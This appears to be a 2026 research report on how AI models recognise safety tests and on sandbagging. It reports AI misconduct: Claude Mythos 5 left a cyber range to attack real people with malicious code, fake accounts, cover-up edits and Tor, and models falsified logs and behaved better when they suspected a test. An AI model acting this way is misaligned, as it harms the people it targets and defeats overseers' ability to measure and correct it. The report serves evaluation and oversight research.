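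*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) presents AISI's latest results from testing models before release. In 96% of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

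Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, measures something different: the share of automated audit transcripts in which readouts of the model's internal activity connect its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the model's system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count towards the figure, which was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

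AISI's 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested, regardless of what it did next. Anthropic's 43% is the share of transcripts in which awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a choice, whether or not the model wrote about it. The figures measure different things and come from different tests, so dividing one by the other would not show how often suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

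The 43% comes closer to answering the third question, but cheema complains that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. Awareness might have led the model to refuse a request it would otherwise have carried out, or to take a risk because it thought nobody could get hurt. Both cases would count towards the 43%, but a regulator would draw opposite conclusions from them. The score also depends on a judge's reading of the internal evidence. To confirm that awareness caused a choice, Anthropic would have to change the model's awareness and see whether the choice changed too.

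Other published scores are no easier to compare. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, but this score could measure something different from the others.

Counts of how often models write that they are being tested will probably become less reliable. In an AISI test, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, even when the problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could easily recognise a test without mentioning it. 凤凰网科技 also reports OpenAI's finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored.

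### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI, working with Apollo Research, found no tendency for o3 to misbehave less as its awareness of being tested rose. This suggests that awareness does not simply make models behave better. Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. It includes suspecting a test, but also thoughts such as whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut.

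During one stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased in many of the tests. Two of them show how differently things went between the end of that stretch and the released model:

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
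|---|---|---|
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty for high scores | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |

The model reasoned more about oversight and behaved worse in the first test, but in the second it wrote almost nothing about oversight and behaved far better. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to keep thoughts about oversight out of its reasoning.

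Metagaming was very rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures suggest that d is close to zero for ordinary work, at least for suspicions that a model writes down. They can't be used to estimate d for the high-stakes tasks that AISI simulates, because those tasks hardly ever occur in such traffic.

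A later OpenAI experiment helps explain why awareness has no fixed effect. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared each model's success rate in safety evaluations with its rate in similar situations in production (real use). All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

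That is only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what the agents knew. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective did. Giving it the correct objective moved the success rate substantially in one direction, and giving it an incorrect one moved the rate substantially in the other. For example, an agent might treat a restriction as an obstacle if it thinks the testers are measuring persistence, but stop and ask if it thinks they are measuring caution.

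This is some of the most direct evidence on the third question, because the researchers intervened instead of counting remarks. It is partly reassuring, since it suggests that these evaluations make the models look less safe than they are. But the comparison with production depends on how similar the situations were, and a model that correctly guessed the objective could look safer than it is.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems at first to contradict the finding that mentioning an evaluation makes no difference. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. One added line told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line did more than announce a test, though. It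 also said what the test measured, so the two results may agree.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. Still, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other honeypots, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Its good record may therefore be partly due to recognising honeypots. AISI and Anthropic disagree over a similar question, whether newer models behaved better after the July incident because of training or because they noticed the test, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

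### Making the test more realistic

Evaluators can measure the effect by running the same task in a more realistic and a less realistic version. If the model behaves worse when the test is harder to recognise, the result from the less realistic version was probably too favourable. AISI's copy of Claude Code makes this comparison possible. Sonnet 4.5 compared sessions from AISI's copy with sessions from basic Petri, and judged AISI's to be less like an evaluation 74% of the time.

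Developers can build more realistic tests because they hold records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations, keeps the opening of each one, and has a new model continue from there. Because real people wrote the openings, they contain few of the clues that reveal a scenario is invented.

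Such conversations are good for finding common faults, but they give a model few chances to do something catastrophic. If testers add a rare and dangerous opportunity, they may reintroduce the clue that made AISI's sabotage scenarios recognisable as tests. Outside testers seldom have access to these conversations.

An unchanged result also does not prove that awareness has no effect, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests. To check this, testers need a measure of realism, and *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that nobody can validate one without data from deployment. A probe or a count of written suspicions may work well on test scenarios, but testers want to know whether it also tracks how the model will act when the stakes are real. They cannot observe that beforehand for a model they do not trust.

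Attempts to make a test more realistic can also select for conversations in which the tested model suspects a test but doesn't say so. In Petri, the model that runs the test can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach if the tested model voices suspicion. The final version then contains fewer mentions of testing, which might be because it is more convincing or just because the tested model didn't voice its suspicion. Souly and colleagues expect this to matter little for current models, but they report results for both the final version and all versions so that readers can compare them.

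### Suppressing the model's sense of a test

With white-box access, testers can leave the scenario alone and change the model's internal state. Researchers call this steering. They find a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as fake or suspicious content, and subtract some of it while the model works:

h′ = h − αv.

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, h′ is the altered list, and α sets the strength of the change. The testers then run the same scenario with and without the subtraction. If the concept represents the model's belief that it is in a test, the difference in behaviour between the two runs is an estimate of b_R − b_T.

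*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic identified features that had become more prominent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training, many of them related to tests or fakery, and suppressed some of them. When Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, also reports that adding awareness reduces covert harmful behaviour. Awareness therefore seems to have improved this model's test results, whereas OpenAI's agents did worse in evaluations than in production.

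The result has other possible explanations. A model's sense that something is fake or suspicious also helps it turn down fraudsters, so removing that sense could make the model more gullible as well as less aware of the test. Strong steering can also damage a model's reasoning in general. Testers can check for such damage by suppressing unrelated features to the same degree. If that causes as much misbehaviour, the loss of awareness is not the explanation.

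Finding no change in behaviour can also mislead testers. The model may store its recognition of a test in several places, so that suppressing one feature stops it from mentioning the test without removing that recognition. Testers who saw the model mention the test less often but behave the same could wrongly conclude that awareness had no effect.

### Looking for the effect in benchmark scores

Psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, offers an approach that needs no access to a model's internals. AISI applied it to safety benchmarks in a 2026 analysis. Psychometricians study the pattern of answers across many test-takers and many questions, and ask whether the questions all measure the same trait. A standard model gives the chance that test-taker i answers question j in the desired way as

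P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

For a safety benchmark, each model would have one θ, its general tendency to act safely. Each question would have its own b, which is how strongly it tempts models to act unsafely, and its own a, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would act safely on obvious test questions more often than its answers to well-disguised ones predict. Suppose those answers predict that it will act safely on 70% of the obvious questions, but it does so on 95%. Something besides a general tendency to act safely is then probably affecting its answers. The model may recognise the obvious questions as tests, or the developer may have trained it on similar questions.

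The method can miss the effect if every model behaves better on the obvious questions to the same degree, because those questions will then look less tempting and every model will seem to fit. The same happens if a model recognises all the questions equally well, because its θ will then be too high throughout. Psychometricians also usually have hundreds or thousands of test-takers, whereas there are far fewer frontier models, and many are successive versions from the same few companies.

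## The July 2026 incident at the UK institute and its two explanations

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. The 122 runs measured how well the models could hack. As usual in its cyber tests at the time, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents left the simulated networks and acted against real people and organisations. The capability evaluation therefore also produced evidence about the models' propensities, under conditions that no tester would create on purpose.

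AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

### What the agents did and how AISI noticed

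In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted such code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages meant to get people, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. One agent publicly offered help to other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

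The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert person, with no technical barrier as a backup.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. An agent that stayed on an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

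### How much the faulty instructions explain

In some runs, AISI set up the prompt incorrectly, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. This resembles the unsolvable task in AISI's cheating study. AISI also did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

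The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left on GitHub, and the faulty prompts affected only some of the runs. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The incident does prove that the model can behave this way without anyone asking it to.

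### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model sincerely believed this, the incident might be mostly a misunderstanding. AISI tested that idea in the investigation it published on October 23.

A model on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, so the scaffold replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the exercise did not cover these people. The model then resumed its task from the edited summary. Another language model simulated the results of its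 commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's statements about its targets therefore had little to do with what it did to them. Its arguments were also poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They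 call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the goal of completing the task. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

### The same temptation for eight models

To see whether the behaviour was peculiar to Mythos 5, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of many failed attempts, and the model could go on to attack someone outside the stated scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not:

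| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
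| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did this far less often. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported this rise in September. Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 0%, but it mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 could therefore have a rate above zero against an easier target, as could a more capable model with the same tendencies. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its history in 153 of its 200 runs.

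### Better training or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the incident on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their investigations were not fully independent.

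Anthropic's case for better training rests partly on its earlier report on four other incidents, published in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across Anthropic's released models. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced this reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic offers updated training as a hypothesis and found no single root cause for the fault in Mythos 5.

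AISI could not rule out that the newer Claude models held back because they recognised the test. In its simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the task was for. The newer Claude models showed much higher awareness of being tested. AISI therefore says it cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

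Some arithmetic shows why the attack rates alone can't settle this. Let r be the share of runs that a model recognises as a test of its conduct, and assume that it never attacks in those runs. If b is its attack rate in the other runs, then

observed attack rate = (1 − r) × b.

Opus 5's observed rate was 1%. If training alone explains this, b (the rate when the model doesn't recognise the test) has fallen to 1%. If recognition alone explains it, b is still about 60%, as for Mythos 5, and r (the share of runs in which Opus 5 recognised the test) is about 98%. If both contributed, b might be 10% and r 90%. All three cases give an observed rate of about 1%, but the risk to a company that gave the model a real hacking job would be very different in each.

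Recognition would have to be nearly perfect to be the only cause. For Mythos 5.1, with a rate of 0.3%, r would have to be 99.5%. That is high but not absurd, given that the model's successor considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of another AISI test. A mixture of the two causes seems more likely than either alone, though neither organisation has measured the proportions.

The replay of the original incident is just as ambiguous. When the researchers started Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 from the edited summary, with the attack already under way, both frequently continued it. Only Opus 5.5 never did. Training may have taught the first two not to start such an attack without teaching them to abandon one in progress. Or they may have found the replay more convincing, since it was based on a real incident and models generally questioned its tool results less often than those in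 the invented challenges. AISI's reading of the transcripts suggests that Opus 5.5 may have never continued the attack partly because it suspected an alignment test.

### An experiment that would separate them

Testers could distinguish the two explanations by suppressing a newer model's awareness of the test and changing nothing else. In 100 of the simulated challenges run this way, Opus 5 should attack about once if training is the whole explanation and about 60 times if recognition is. Even a few dozen runs would be enough to tell these extremes apart, and a result in between would suggest how much each cause contributed.

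Anthropic is well placed to try this by steering, with the usual checks that steering hasn't damaged the model's reasoning or left it aware of the test without saying so. AISI could make its simulation more convincing, until the newer models suspect an alignment test as rarely as Mythos 5 did. If they still hardly ever attacked, the case that better training explains their low attack rate would be much stronger.

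A third experiment would vary the training. Anthropic could train two copies of a model, one with the new alignment exercises and one without, and compare their attack rates. Its existing experiment was similar but measured biased reasoning, not attacks. Anthropic would also have to make sure that the exercises had not simply made the model better at recognising tests. AISI can't run this comparison, and its study lists its lack of information about training as a limitation.

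### Four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems

On July 21, a week before AISI's alert, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems, and the September assessment added a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

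In the case that most concerns Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it stated in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It stopped the attack when it eventually realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack,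 Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic has studied the fourth case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in less depth.

In these cases, models behaved worse when they believed they were in an exercise, whereas AISI's concern is that the newer models behaved better because they believed they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing simulation awareness, which can make a test overstate the harm a model would do in real use, from awareness of an alignment evaluation, which can make the test understate it. Either could lead a model to write "this is probably a test", so a simple count of such remarks would not distinguish them. Testers therefore cannot assume that awareness has biased a result in a particular direction.

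They also can't assume that the belief caused the conduct. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs without the preceding context, and those copies were much more likely to read the outputs as coming from a real system. When there were clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This matches AISI's replay. The model may have formed the belief partly because it was pursuing the task.

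Models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic. Such mistakes are another reason not to dismiss a bad test result just because the model called its surroundings simulated.

Anthropic also tried to replicate the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Both newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, as it was in the replication. Their rates in AISI's challenges were 1% and 0.3%. The gap shows how much the result depends on the scenario. Anthropic's scenario included a task that could not be solved within the stated scope.

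Before these incidents, Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic admits that it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added tests of this kind, but expects that other gaps remain.

### Making the tests safe without making them useless

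After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In its announcement of the October investigation, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By October 1, AISI had made three changes and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work:

- Testers now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in cyber ranges, and can control it more finely.
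- Monitors watch evaluations as they run and can flag or block out-of-scope actions.
- AISI redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and added checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

Testing of the most capable models has continued. On December 2, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI has built.

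Each change can make a test less informative. Restricting internet access, for example, may lower scores. A full simulation is safer, but 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. AISI therefore left the model out of its main analysis of the incident replay, and the model's 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. As models get better at detecting simulations, evaluators may learn the least about real-world behavior from the safest tests.

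Live monitoring may allow testers to keep a real connection, but if a monitor blocks the first forbidden step, testers can't see what the model would have done next. In July, Mythos 5 created fake identities to support its malicious code and edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it. If a monitor had blocked the original submission, it would have prevented the attack on the maintainer, but AISI would not have seen these later actions.

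The monitor also has to avoid accepting the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. AISI's July alert came from traffic leaving the network, so it did not depend on the model's reasoning.

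## What laws and company policies make depend on evaluation results

A misleading test result does harm when people base decisions on it. As of December 2026, the European Union is the only jurisdiction covered here whose law both requires developers to test their most capable models and lets authorities test them. California has a disclosure law in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Britain and the US federal government rely on voluntary testing. Australia has announced a mandatory scheme but has not yet passed a law to create it.

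### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's testing duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under *Article 55*, as activemind.legal reproduces it, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article sets no pass mark and does not mention sandbagging, evaluation awareness or elicitation.

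These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A provider that breaks them now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, Mills (2026) gives these figures but wrongly applies the testing duty to "high-risk AI", a separate category for uses such as recruitment software.

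The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warns its members not to read it as a general slowdown. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The same office therefore supervises both a company's chatbot and the company's own model behind it.

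### The Commission's power to run its own tests

The Omnibus did not change the AI Office's power to evaluate models. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Office test a model when the documents it has requested from the provider are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Act does not require the Office to test every model before release.

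The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level of access the provider's own employees have. With the weights, its testers could train a suspect model on a correct demonstration, the one method that reliably removed sandbagging in the auditing game. The regulation also covers access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is in use, which seems to allow experiments that steer a model's awareness of being tested. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider does not learn the test questions.

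In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. It needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, so a worrying evaluation score would not be enough by itself.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and must consider whether those experts have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both test models under agreements with developers. The Commission may therefore have to choose between experience with frontier models and independence from the companies.

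### The Code of Practice and sandbagging

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail missing from Article 55. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET also judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

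The Code covers all three kinds of evaluation gaming to some extent:

- Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, with sandbagging as the named example. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model.
- The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to know that someone is evaluating it.
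- Evaluations must have "external validity", which means that their results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test.
- For a test's internal validity, the Code suggests detailed inspection of transcripts, which could reveal cheating.

Apollo Research (2026) likewise reads the Code as requiring elicitation that minimises sandbagging. But the "state of the art" changes as methods improve, and nobody has a method that reliably detects sandbagging. The Code lists fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computing among the measures a signatory can use, so Mills is only partly right to complain that the EU has not specified which methods would satisfy its mandate. Given the auditing game's results, a signatory that relied on prompts alone would struggle to call its elicitation state of the art.

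Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies meet this standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's elicitation rules, but it relies on what those companies report.

The AI Office sees more. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a report that includes all the relevant evaluation results, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a typical run looks like, but they are a weak check for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one such run is

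1 − (1 − p)⁵.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs, this gives a 49% chance of seeing an attempt at least once. For behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the chance is 5%. The Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour at least once.

The Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later, and does not approve the model beforehand. If a developer's tests have missed something, the public may already be using the model when a regulator first reads about the tests.

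### What a result decides under the Code

Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers defined by what the model can do, and may also include its propensities in the definition. They describe in advance the safeguards each tier will need. They can then release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as under-elicitation. This formally puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive test does not make a risk acceptable, but the developer also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

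A low score can spare the developer some of this work. The Code calls a model "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions in comparison with an older model whose risks the developer has already judged acceptable:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
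3. The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason, that would point to a materially higher risk.

A developer whose model qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. A model that sandbagged on the benchmarks could therefore avoid the scrutiny most likely to expose it. The Code limits this danger by applying its elicitation standard to the benchmarks and requiring a margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. But the third condition excludes only differences the developer knows about or has reason to suspect, and if the sandbagging succeeded, the developer would have no reason to suspect it.

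The Code also exempts signatories from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. If the model only seems less capable because of sandbagging, the company may leave a dangerous model poorly guarded.

The Code does require developers to update the report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of their evaluations. Evidence that a model recognises most of its propensity tests could well meet this condition, although the developer is again the first to judge whether it does.

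### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how the results affect its safeguards. Companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators when they release a new model.

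The statute does not set the thresholds or a standard for elicitation, and it does not mention sandbagging. California does not test the models itself. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow a published framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly and reasonably believes a sandbagging model's test results can therefore publish a false conclusion without violating the ban.

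SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident if a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The rule excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers therefore do not have to report every successful stress test, but a developer could also catch a model sandbagging in such a test and not have to report it as an incident. The rule probably would not cover Mythos 5's use of fake identities in July either, because the model deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic.

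New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not make a model's release depend on any test result. The bill that legislators first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

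### How OpenAI's policy turns a result into safeguards

Since SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, the effect of an evaluation result depends on that company's policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it can meaningfully help novices (people with only basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat.

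A new model goes through the following steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with indicator levels it has set in advance.
2. If the scores suggest that the model may have reached a threshold, specialists can carry out slower and more expensive tests, such as expert red teaming.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to treat the model as High or Critical.
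4. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs them during development too.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

A model that sandbags in the first step may never reach the second, and would then be released with ordinary protections even if it could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing versions that rarely refuse and by using the best scaffolds available. Its framework also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. But the framework lists sandbagging only as a research category, with no threshold of its own, so evidence that a model sandbags does not automatically trigger safeguards.

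OpenAI's policy lets the company use its own judgement to apply safeguards without proof that a model has reached a threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It knowingly risked a false alarm, since the system may have been below the threshold.

OpenAI's framework depends less directly on propensity evaluations, because its thresholds concern what a model can do. These evaluations matter when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company can argue that a capable model is safe partly because the model has shown few signs of deception or scheming. If the model behaved well only in tests, that argument would be weaker, but the model's High or Critical rating would not change.

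### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A company could still decide to delay a release because of a bad result, but the order does not require it to.

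The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework deals with sandbagging or evaluation awareness. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, still depends on agreements with developers for access, and its independence is uncertain. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

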